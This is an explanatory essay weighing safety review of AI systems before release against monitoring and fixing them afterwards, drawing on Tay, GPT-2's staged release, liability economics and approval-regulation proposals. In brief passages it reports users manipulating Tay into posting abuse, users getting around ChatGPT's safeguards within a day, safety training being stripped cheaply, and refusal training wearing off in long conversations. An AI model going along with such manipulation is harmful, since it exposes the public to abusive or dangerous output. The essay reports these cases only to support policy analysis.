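# Reviewing AI before release or responding after it fails: the effect on failures and public trust

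## What review before release and response after failure mean

An AI developer can look for a system's faults before the public gets access and hold the system back until they are fixed, or it can release the system, monitor it and correct it when something goes wrong. Nearly every developer does some of both, so the disagreement is about where most of the effort should go. Some people think that safety and ethical review before release prevents more harm and leaves the public less distrustful. Others think that most failures only show up in use, and that early release with close monitoring and quick fixes works better.

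Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a small, early case that involved both review before release and response after failure. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24, and designed it to pick up habits of speech from the people who talked to it. Some of them fed it abuse, which Tay repeated on command and, as Reason (2016) pointed out, also drew on when answering other users. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and some were racist, sexist and anti-Semitic.

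Microsoft did quite a lot of review before releasing Tay. The company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes filtering, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests under varied conditions. Microsoft also had a reassuring precedent in XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people in China were using. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but, in its own words, made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

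A better review could have drawn on earlier failures, because this general type of failure was already known. The news site NDTV listed earlier bots that had gone wrong, including *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 guessing game whose bot also learned from its conversations and ran into trouble once the game became popular on Reddit. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software which changes in response to its users always has this sort of weakness. In their view, Microsoft needed to expect some attack, though not to guess which one, and to have people check Tay's tweets before they were published, at least for the first day. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted by Fortune (2016), suggested much the same, along with a list of blocked terms, and accepted that replies would have been slower.

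This would have been practical. At ten seconds a tweet, 96,000 tweets take about 270 hours to read, which is eleven or twelve people reading around the clock for a day. Miller and his co-authors say that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. That is probably too strong, since tired readers miss things, but the checks would likely have stopped the worst of them. Microsoft drew a different lesson, writing that nobody can fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes" and that developers have to improve their systems with many people, often in public. The facts fit both readings fairly well.

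### The forms each approach takes

Review before release means any examination of a system for safety or ethical problems that takes place before the public can use it and that can change, delay or stop the release. The last condition matters. A careful study that arrives when nobody is willing to alter the product is not review in this sense. There are four main forms:

| Form | Who examines the system | Can it stop the release? | Who sees the findings? |
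|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | Only if management agrees | Usually the developer alone, unless it publishes a summary |
| Ethics panel | A committee or office that considers likely effects on people and society | Depends on its charter; many panels only advise | Often only the people who asked for the advice |
| Outside testing | Independent specialists or a government institute | Usually not; the developer decides what to do with the results | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
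| Government approval | A public authority, under a law that forbids sale without its consent | Yes | Often the public in part, without trade secrets |

New drugs normally need this kind of government approval, which lawyers call approval regulation. In AI, most review so far has been pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. An ethics panel may still object to a system that passes every technical test, for example because of what the system would do to people who never agreed to its use.

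Each column of the table matters in practice. The developer's staff know the system best, but they work for the organisation that loses most from a delay. A reviewer without a veto has to rely on persuasion. If nobody publishes the findings, outsiders can't check the work or be reassured by it. These features vary independently. For example, a government institute may test AI models without the power to block them, and an internal board may hold a full veto that nobody outside the company knows about.

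Response after failure means acting once harm or controversy has occurred. The quickest form is a rollback, which can take minutes. The developer restores an earlier version or switches the system off, as Microsoft did. A recall corrects or withdraws a defective product already on the market, and either the maker or a regulator can start one. Incident reporting gathers accounts of what went wrong so that other developers can avoid it. It is part of post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of reports about how a product performs in use. Lawsuits, which can take years, make the developer pay for the harm, and a ban takes the product away from everyone.

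At least two practices, liability and staged release, combine both approaches. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies after the harm, but a developer who expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand. Staged release gives access first to a small or selected group and widens it as evidence accumulates, so any failures that group experiences can be corrected before release to everyone else.

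### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

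Collingridge used the car as an example. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, too many other things depended on the car. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

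Collingridge thought forecasting was hopeless at the early stage, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. This requires keeping several options open and avoiding large fixed costs. He also warned, as Genus and Stirling report, that competition makes this harder, because rivals put their effort into improving one design and stop exploring alternatives. His advice relies on correcting mistakes after the event, but somebody has to make the technology correctable beforehand, so it doesn't fully support either review before release or response after failure.

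Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing cannot know how much to spend on it, since the mistakes might be trivial or rare. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have judged how much to spend on monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy concludes that some prediction is necessary, but that most technologies allow it to some degree. People in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the first cars.

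The historical record mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, finds that the tension is real but hinders control less than Collingridge suggested. New technologies often carry old risks, as when a new factory process emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understand. Control worked less well where the mechanism of harm was itself new, where the risk depended heavily on how people reacted to the technology, or where the technology was broad and hard to define. The last two conditions largely apply to general-purpose AI. Tay is hard to classify because the harm came from how people behaved, but earlier bots had already shown how people behave.

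Governments and scholars have tried to address the first half of the dilemma by studying technologies earlier. Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform the people who make decisions about it. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created an office to give the U.S. Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the office produced about 750 reports and other documents before Congress cut off its funding in 1995, and some critics found it too slow for the pace of legislation. It could inform Congress but had no power to stop a product. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes a Dutch and Danish variant that shifts the effort from judging impacts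 to involving more people in design.

Anticipatory governance goes further in this direction. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Scientists, social scientists and members of the public work through several plausible futures rather than predicting one, in the hope of finding options between simply going ahead with a technology and banning it. Guston reports that one such workshop led researchers building a device for early diagnosis to change the focus of their work. This is some evidence that early discussion can redirect a project, but it doesn't show that the change prevented a failure.

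### Fewer failures and less distrust

The case for review before release is that it reduces both failures and public distrust, but it could do either without the other. A thorough but secret review might prevent a disaster without changing public opinion, because the public would not know about the disaster it prevented, while a worthless seal of approval might raise trust for years. Trust is what people believe about a system or institution, and trustworthiness is whether they would be right to believe it. Review can affect one much more than the other.

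Failures can be measured as the number of serious incidents per user or per hour of use. It is better to compare this rate in similar products before and after a change in the rules, or in two countries with different rules, than to compare reviewed products with unreviewed ones. The latter comparison can badly mislead because authorities tend to send riskier products to stricter review. A reviewed system that helps to diagnose cancer may well cause more harm than an unreviewed one that recommends songs, even if the review was excellent. Records of what reviewers found, and of what developers then changed, are also useful. They show that review catches faults, but not how many of those faults the developer could have fixed cheaply after release.

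Measuring distrust requires other methods. People who tell a poll that they want independent review may still distrust a system that has passed it. In an experiment, researchers can tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that an outside body tested a system, then compare how much the two halves trust it and whether they would use it. It would be better still to track trust and actual use over time, as a review system is introduced or a scandal breaks. Microsoft's Tay illustrates why failures and distrust need separate measures. Switching the bot off ended the failure, but the controversy continued. Although Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets, Fortune noted that screenshots of them were still circulating.

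### A rule for when review pays

The following rule is an illustration, with invented numbers, of what the two sides disagree about. Review before release pays when

p × q × H × (1 − r) > C

where

- p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw,
- q is the chance that review catches the flaw if it is there (and that somebody then fixes it),
- H is the harm the flaw would do after release if nobody corrected it,
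- r is the share of that harm that fast correction would avoid anyway,
- C is the cost of the review, including delay and good products wrongly blocked.

Suppose that p is 5%, q is 40% and H is $200 million. Review then has a 2% chance of catching a serious flaw, so on average it intercepts $4 million of harm. The developer would have prevented some of this harm anyway by correcting the system quickly after release. If r is 25%, the benefit of review is $3 million. If r is 90%, it is $0.4 million. A review that costs $1 million in total is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, and it breaks even when r is 75%.

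Microsoft corrected its mistake with Tay within a day, but r was probably low because most of the damage also happened within that day. The value of r depends on how fast the correction is relative to the harm. The value of q depends on the kind of review. It was evidently low for the stress tests that Microsoft ran, and it would have been much higher if people had read the tweets before they went out.

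The rule uses a single figure for H, which does not distinguish many small harms from a rare catastrophe. Late correction does nothing for harm that nobody can undo, and the rule includes lost trust only if someone estimates its value and adds it to H. Two people could agree on p and H and still reach opposite conclusions about review, so the dispute is largely about q, r and C. Those who favour review think that competent examiners find a large share of serious flaws and that much of the harm is done before anyone can react. Those who favour early release think that examiners miss most of what real users will find, that software is quick to fix, and that people lose more from delay than is apparent, because those who would have benefited from a late or blocked product seldom know what they missed.

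## The case for review before release

People who favour review before release point first to harm that fast correction cannot undo. A company can switch off a chatbot it hosts, but if strangers copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, the company cannot recall every copy. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example. So even a review that catches few flaws may be justified if the harm is large enough.

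Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the United States set up its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and passed its main banking reform only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. They think waiting could be fatal with an AI system that surpasses people in general intelligence, because there may be no way to recover. Unlike the point about copied weights, this argument is more persuasive the more likely such a system seems.

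Supporters of review doubt that lawsuits, the usual remedy after harm occurs, would work well for AI. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, argues that the rewards of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) go to a few firms while the risks fall on nearly everyone. If a flood of convincing false news harms each reader a little, no single reader has much reason to sue, and few could tell which model wrote it. A developer that caused a real catastrophe would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

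Competition adds to the problem because a company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. CFG cites Uber, whose engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car because they worried it would make the car look overly cautious beside its rivals. In 2018 the car killed a pedestrian. A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive advantage of skipping tests, at least within one country. CFG also wants governments to cooperate across borders.

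Fines may not have the same effect as review before release. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes them as often just another expense for rich technology companies. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell its product in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how the government tested Clark Stanley's snake oil in 1916, found that it was mostly mineral oil and fined him $20. Lawmakers could set much higher fines, so this is an argument against small fines more than against fines in general.

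The remaining argument is that a design is cheapest to change early, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Training one of the leading models cost over $100 million in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, so a developer that finds a basic flaw after training will be tempted to patch it rather than start again. CFG also wants review to start before development because somebody could steal a dangerous model even if the company never releases it. But reviewers know least at this stage. CFG notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. CFG takes this as a reason to intervene earlier, but it is at least as good a reason to monitor closely after release.

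### When rules beforehand do better than liability

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell offered a general way to think about these worries. He asked when society should control a risk through safety rules and when it should leave the risk to lawsuits.

Liability can work very well in principle. As Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose its precautions to minimise

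x + p(x) × h

where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. This sum is also the total cost to society, so the company picks the level of care that is best for everyone, and no regulator has to tell it what that is. Any case for review has to show where this reasoning breaks down. Shavell looks at four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

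Liability works better than approval when the company knows more about the risk than the authorities do, because it leaves the decision to the company. This weakly favours liability for frontier models. The developer trained the model, can run any test on it and knows what more safeguards would cost. But developers often can't predict how their models will behave, and governments have information about weapons that they don't share. Approval can also narrow the gap in knowledge by making the developer hand over its evidence, which *Certified Safe* lists among the advantages of approval.

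Developers' limited ability to pay favors review before release, at least for very large harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion could spend $2 billion on safeguards that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguards are well worth buying because they prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the safeguards reduce its own expected loss by only $250 million, and it has no financial reason to buy them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It hardly matters for everyday mistakes, which a big developer can easily pay for, but it may matter a lot for people who modify a model. CFG reports that stripping out a model's safety training can cost as little as $200, and somebody who does that may have almost nothing to lose.

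The chance that a company will escape being sued also favours review. Victims may not know that an AI model was involved, or may be unable to prove which one. Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. If victims win in only one case out of four, making the company pay four times the harm when it loses brings its expected payment into line with the harm. But for large harms, the company may be unable to pay the multiplied damages, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Liability works better where the victim can easily see what happened, for example when a user has a saved conversation containing dangerous advice.

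Administrative cost is the condition that most clearly favours liability. Courts and lawyers get involved only when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to examine harmless products too. Shavell (2012) adds that this saving lets courts look at each case in more detail. However, Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Frontier models are also few, and so expensive to train that examining each one would add fairly little to the total cost. Delay, which isn't an administrative cost in Shavell's sense, is probably the bigger drawback of review.

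The importance of each of Shavell's conditions depends on the size and kind of harm, so counting them doesn't settle the matter. Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible, with lawsuits handling typical accidents and regulators handling serious hazards to health and the environment. A frontier model can cause both kinds of harm. An embarrassing or costly wrong answer looks like a typical accident, while help with a biological weapon looks like the hazards that governments already regulate. Shavell's conditions therefore make a fairly good case for reviewing models for catastrophic risks, and a much weaker one for reviewing everything that might go wrong.

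### Why review and liability can work better together

A company may take the wrong amount of care even if it can pay damages and victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) attributes this to uncertainty about the law. Under negligence, the most common form of liability, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. The company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

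Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $10 million of extra testing would cut a model's expected harm from $100 million to $85 million. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $15 million of harm. But if the law is so vague that the developer sees a 50% chance of losing in court without the testing and a 49% chance with it, testing lowers its expected damages only from $50 million to about $42 million. That saving is less than the cost of the testing, so the developer skips it. If the law is clear enough that testing cuts the chance of losing from 50% to 20%, expected damages fall to $17 million, and the developer would pay up to $33 million for testing that is worth only $15 million to society.

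Companies therefore tend to take too little care when the law is vague and too much when it is only slightly uncertain. A minimum safety standard always increases care, so it helps when the law is vague and does harm when companies are already overcautious. Kolstad and his co-authors also found that lawmakers should set a lower standard when companies can also be sued, because the threat of lawsuits already makes companies take some care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed in a comment on the article that its argument needs an additional mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports combining the two, but on the grounds that money can't fully compensate for death or serious injury.

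There is little settled law on what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so AI probably belongs with the cases where the legal standard is vague. In an earlier version of the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of great legal uncertainty and car accidents as an example of very little. Their result supports requiring minimum safety testing for new AI models, alongside lawsuits. It supports relying on a regulator alone to secure the ideal level of safety only where lawsuits have no chance of succeeding. They thought this might be true of harms so new that their consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

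### Gradual adoption when damage may be permanent

Shavell's analysis assumes that someone could in principle estimate the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast society should adopt a technology when people only learn over time whether it is dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

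A sector should switch when

gain now > μ × λ × η × L

where

- μ is the current belief that a disaster will come at all,
- λ is the rate per year at which it arrives if it is coming,
- η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back,
- L is the loss from being stuck, which includes the future damage and the old technology's lost output.

If every sector could always switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Waiting is worthwhile because the damage could be permanent. It also provides information, since each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. For example, suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the technology can cause a disaster, which would then arrive at a rate of 10% a year. Ten years without a disaster would lower that 20% to about 8%, and twenty years would lower it to about 3%.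 So the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as the estimated chance falls. This result doesn't depend on people disliking risk, since Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people care only about the average outcome.

When a technology could do great damage, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster improvement also means that more of the benefit comes in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they might start with the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Sector-specific taxes would correct these incentives.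 If those are impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

For this dispute, the weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the assumption that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so that people learn as much by waiting as by using it. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If most problems only show up in wide use, slow adoption produces less evidence and the case for it is weaker. The model also fits staged release and limits on dangerous uses better than it fits a single examination before release.

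### Confidence in products that buyers cannot judge

Review before release may also build trust. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, developed this argument with Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010). Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones may avoid the whole market. A credible gatekeeper that keeps out enough of the bad products can make people willing to buy, so approval may increase the use of a technology as well as restrict it.

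Suppose that 80 of 100 products are each worth $100 to a buyer, and the other 20 each do $600 of damage. A buyer who picks one at random loses $40 on average, so sensible buyers stay away. If a regulator removes 15 of the bad products, a random choice from the remaining 85 is worth about $59 on average. Buyers gain, and so do the makers of the good products, who could not have proved their quality by themselves.

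However, a worthless seal of approval would also attract buyers. If the regulator approved all 100 products and people trusted it anyway, they would buy and lose an average of $40 each. It is also unclear how much of the AI market has this problem, since chatbots became very popular without government approval. The argument seems more relevant where people can't easily judge the result themselves, such as in medical advice.

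### Proposals for approving frontier AI

Proposals to apply approval regulation to AI differ in how early regulators would step in. The AI Now Institute quotes *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues propose requiring developers to get a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes a more detailed scheme, modelled mainly on the certification of aircraft designs. It would cover only models whose training requires computing power above a high threshold.

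| Stage | What the developer would do | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describe the model and its schedule, estimate how its abilities will grow, and have agreed safety and security measures in place | Grant or refuse permission to train |
| During training | Accept monitoring and plan an experiment for each requirement | List the requirements for legal release |
| After training | Carry out the experiments | Verify the results and, if they are good enough, set the conditions of release |
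| After release | Keep up the required safety and security measures | Enforce the conditions |

Salvador names the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly supported approval regulation by 2024. He also acknowledges serious problems with it. A company might use an unapproved model internally, and computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Above all, somebody has to write requirements that are sufficient for safety and design experiments that reliably test them. Salvador recommends starting both well before any such law takes effect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly complains that under the U.S. government's current evaluations, nobody knows what would make a withheld model safe enough to release.

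Carpenter, whose theory of confidence supports approval in general, is cautious about it for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell consider a scheme in which a developer must run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a licence that depends on them. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer can update a model, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Another obstacle is deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put sensible probabilities on the harms, so it is hard to say how much testing is enough. They also worry that the risks may be transmissible. Most drugs mainly endanger the people who take them, whereas harm from AI could spread to people who never used it.

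CFG's proposal starts earliest, by having governments decide which kinds of system are too dangerous to build and demand safety guarantees before development begins. This would deal with theft and secret internal use better than a check at release. But a developer would have to give guarantees about a model that doesn't exist yet, and CFG doesn't explain what evidence could support those guarantees.

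American developers might challenge any of these schemes in court. Mark and Scher examine a version in which a developer must make a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe, before development starts. The developer would then need approval to train the model, to release the weights and to offer access through other software. They think the scheme would also need to prevent accidents, for example by keeping the model off outside networks and protecting it from theft. A developer could object that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects software. Mark and Scher think it probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow approval rules even if it covered more. The law is unsettled because the government withdrew from a leading case about an encryption program before the Supreme Court could rule. Congress would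 also have to pass a new law, since existing agencies can't claim such a large power for themselves. Mark and Scher expect the largest obstacle to be the slow process agencies must follow to make rules, which may not keep up with AI.

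## The case for releasing, watching and correcting

People who prefer early release think most knowledge about safety comes from use. If so, a rule that delays use also delays that knowledge. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988).

Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with risk, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in Reason's *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, 2007). For example, a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases gives a society resilience.

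### Why trial and error can make people safer

Wildavsky thought that the same things usually bring both danger and safety. Jogging, one of his examples, briefly raises the risk of a heart attack, but people who jog regularly have a lower risk overall. Nobody can work out this balance for something new just by thinking about it, so somebody has to try it, preferably on a small scale where the mistakes are small too. Each mistake teaches people something they can use elsewhere. Wildavsky called the alternative, in which nobody may try anything until they can show it is harmless, "trial without error". It prevents some harm, but it also leaves old dangers in place because safer replacements are never tried.

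A ban can even increase the danger. Wildavsky's example, described on the website Contemporary Thinkers, is a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If regulators forbid it, manufacturers may switch to one they know much less about. He also thought that money, knowledge and spare capacity protect people against dangers that nobody predicted, while a precaution against one danger is wasted if that danger never comes. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, reports his conclusion that a safety rule should save more lives than its cost takes, because regulation makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. This test is reasonable, but it is very hard to count the deaths that a rule's cost causes.

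Wildavsky sometimes favoured anticipation. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people must anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover" when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky recommended anticipation where people can confidently predict a danger and know how to prevent it. He used these exceptions sparingly. Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* (Wildavsky, 1979), that the accident refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the riskiest course.

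Writing about nuclear power in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin objected that trial and error is suitable only when the errors are likely to be small and people will notice them soon. A chatbot's wrong answers about train times meet both conditions, but a model helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't meet the first. Wildavsky's exceptions allow for prevention in the second case, but they give no guidance on a catastrophe that is both irreversible and hard to predict, which is how many people see the worst risks from AI.

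### Benefits that nobody sees

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied similar ideas to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most other problems if they appear.

Thierer's main complaint about prior review is that it causes losses people rarely notice. People who miss out on a useful product seldom know it, so regulators hear much more from people injured by a product, who can complain, sue and talk to reporters. Regulators therefore have reason to be too cautious.

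Some evidence suggests such losses are real. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the economist Joshua Gans, cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. But these inventors feared lawsuits, which people who favour early release usually recommend instead of review, so liability can discourage useful products too. Review also has unseen benefits, because nobody sees the accidents it prevents. Thierer gives a good reason to consider missing products when judging review, but no way to tell how large that loss is.

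### When waiting teaches nothing

Gans makes a more precise argument for early release. In his model, people decide in each of two periods how widely to adopt AI. It may turn out to be harmful, and people can find this out only by using it. If they can also stop using it, they should adopt it fully at once when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where

- b is the benefit of full adoption in one period,
- d is the damage in one period if the technology is harmful, which is larger than b,
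- μ is the chance that it is harmful,
- δ is how much people value the second period relative to the first.

The first two terms are the average gain or loss in the first period. The last term is the gain in the second period, when people continue only if the technology has proved safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology's benefit is $10 million a year, the possible damage is $40 million a year, and the chance of harm is 30%. People value the first and second years equally. Adopting the technology loses $2 million on average in the first year. But there is a 70% chance that it proves safe and brings in $10 million in the second year, which is worth $7 million on average, for a total gain of $5 million. People who wait learn nothing, so they face the same odds a year later, never adopt the technology and gain nothing. In this example, trying the technology makes sense if the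 chance of harm is below 40%, although a single year's use is worthwhile only below 25%.

The assumption that divides Gans from Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours slow adoption, is where the information comes from. Gans calls their assumption, that people learn just as much by waiting, "lab learning", because it is as if researchers could discover the harm in a laboratory. The same example gives quite different answers under the two assumptions:

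| How people can learn about the harm | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | $5 million | Nothing |
| Also through tests that catch half of harmful technologies | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Also through tests that catch all harmful technologies | $5 million | $7 million |

In this example, waiting is better once tests catch about 78% of harmful technologies. So even among people who agree about the size of the risk, the dispute about early release depends heavily on how good the tests are.

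Gans thinks that lab learning works well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, generative AI may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's article, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms are mostly gradual. Gans's case for early release is weaker for risks such as a model knowing how to make a weapon, which testers can at least partly study before the model is released.

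The argument is also weaker if people can't stop using the technology. Suppose the chance of harm in the example is 20% and anyone who adopts the technology in the first year can't stop using it. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth $4 million over the two years. Starting with two thirds of the market, and expanding only if no harm appears, is worth about $4.7 million. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 27% should start with a little under half of the market. Without the chance to learn from a limited start, they should not adopt the technology at all. Gans's model can therefore support a limited start as well as a fast one. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of a pause in AI development.

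### Harm that depends on use

Another argument for early release is that the harm from an AI system often depends more on how people use it than on the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords. An email provider that scans incoming messages, or a bank that checks unusual payments, is more likely to stop the theft. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's validation and far worse in hospitals.

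Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises safety work that treats harm as coming from the model alone. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the training can wear off over a very long conversation. The essay compares this approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. Weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure contributed to the disaster along with the broken levee, but much of the response went into a $14.5 billion flood control system.

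This is a good argument against relying on model tests alone, but it doesn't fully support releasing first. The essay points out that car makers have to plan for "ordinary abuse", meaning predictable misuse, even if their contracts forbid it. An AI developer could do the same before release, as Miller and his co-authors thought Microsoft should have done with Tay. Some dangers also depend much more on the model than others do. A bank can block a suspicious payment, but there may be no similar checkpoint to stop someone who uses a model to design a pathogen.

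In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that keeping dangerous models away from the public can't be the main defence, and that society has to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central, with model alignment as only one defence among several. They accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

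Resilience requires a lot of preparation. Gans suggests that a library could now give historical records time stamps that nobody can alter later, so that people could expose AI forgeries. He also mentions better cybersecurity, education and social security. Unless governments and companies build these defences before they are needed, early release exposes people to more harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that this is happening in American critical infrastructure, where companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks.

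### Staged release

Staged release tests a system by releasing it to a limited group first. This gives better evidence than laboratory tests about how people will use the system, and it exposes fewer people to any mistake than releasing it to everyone at once.

OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. In February it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Meanwhile, OpenAI studied how to detect the model's text, and outside researchers studied how convincing people found it and whether extremists could adapt the model.

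The delay gave researchers some time, but it is hard to say whether it prevented any harm. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI did, so OpenAI did not fully control the schedule. OpenAI also published the weights at each stage, so it could have held back the next version but not withdrawn the last one.

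OpenAI ran its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers, so it could monitor customers and cut them off. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), it reported that it had worried a lot about political disinformation but found that real misuse was much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI came to call its approach iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of increasingly capable models, learns from the use of each one and gives society time to adjust. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

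Iterative deployment limits how much more capable each new model is, but not necessarily how many people get it. It can work well if the next model's failures resemble the last one's and are not much worse. If a new model suddenly gains a dangerous ability, millions of people may get that ability at once. OpenAI also earns money from releasing models, so it has a financial reason to believe that release is the best way to learn. That is a reason to want someone else to examine the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

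### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

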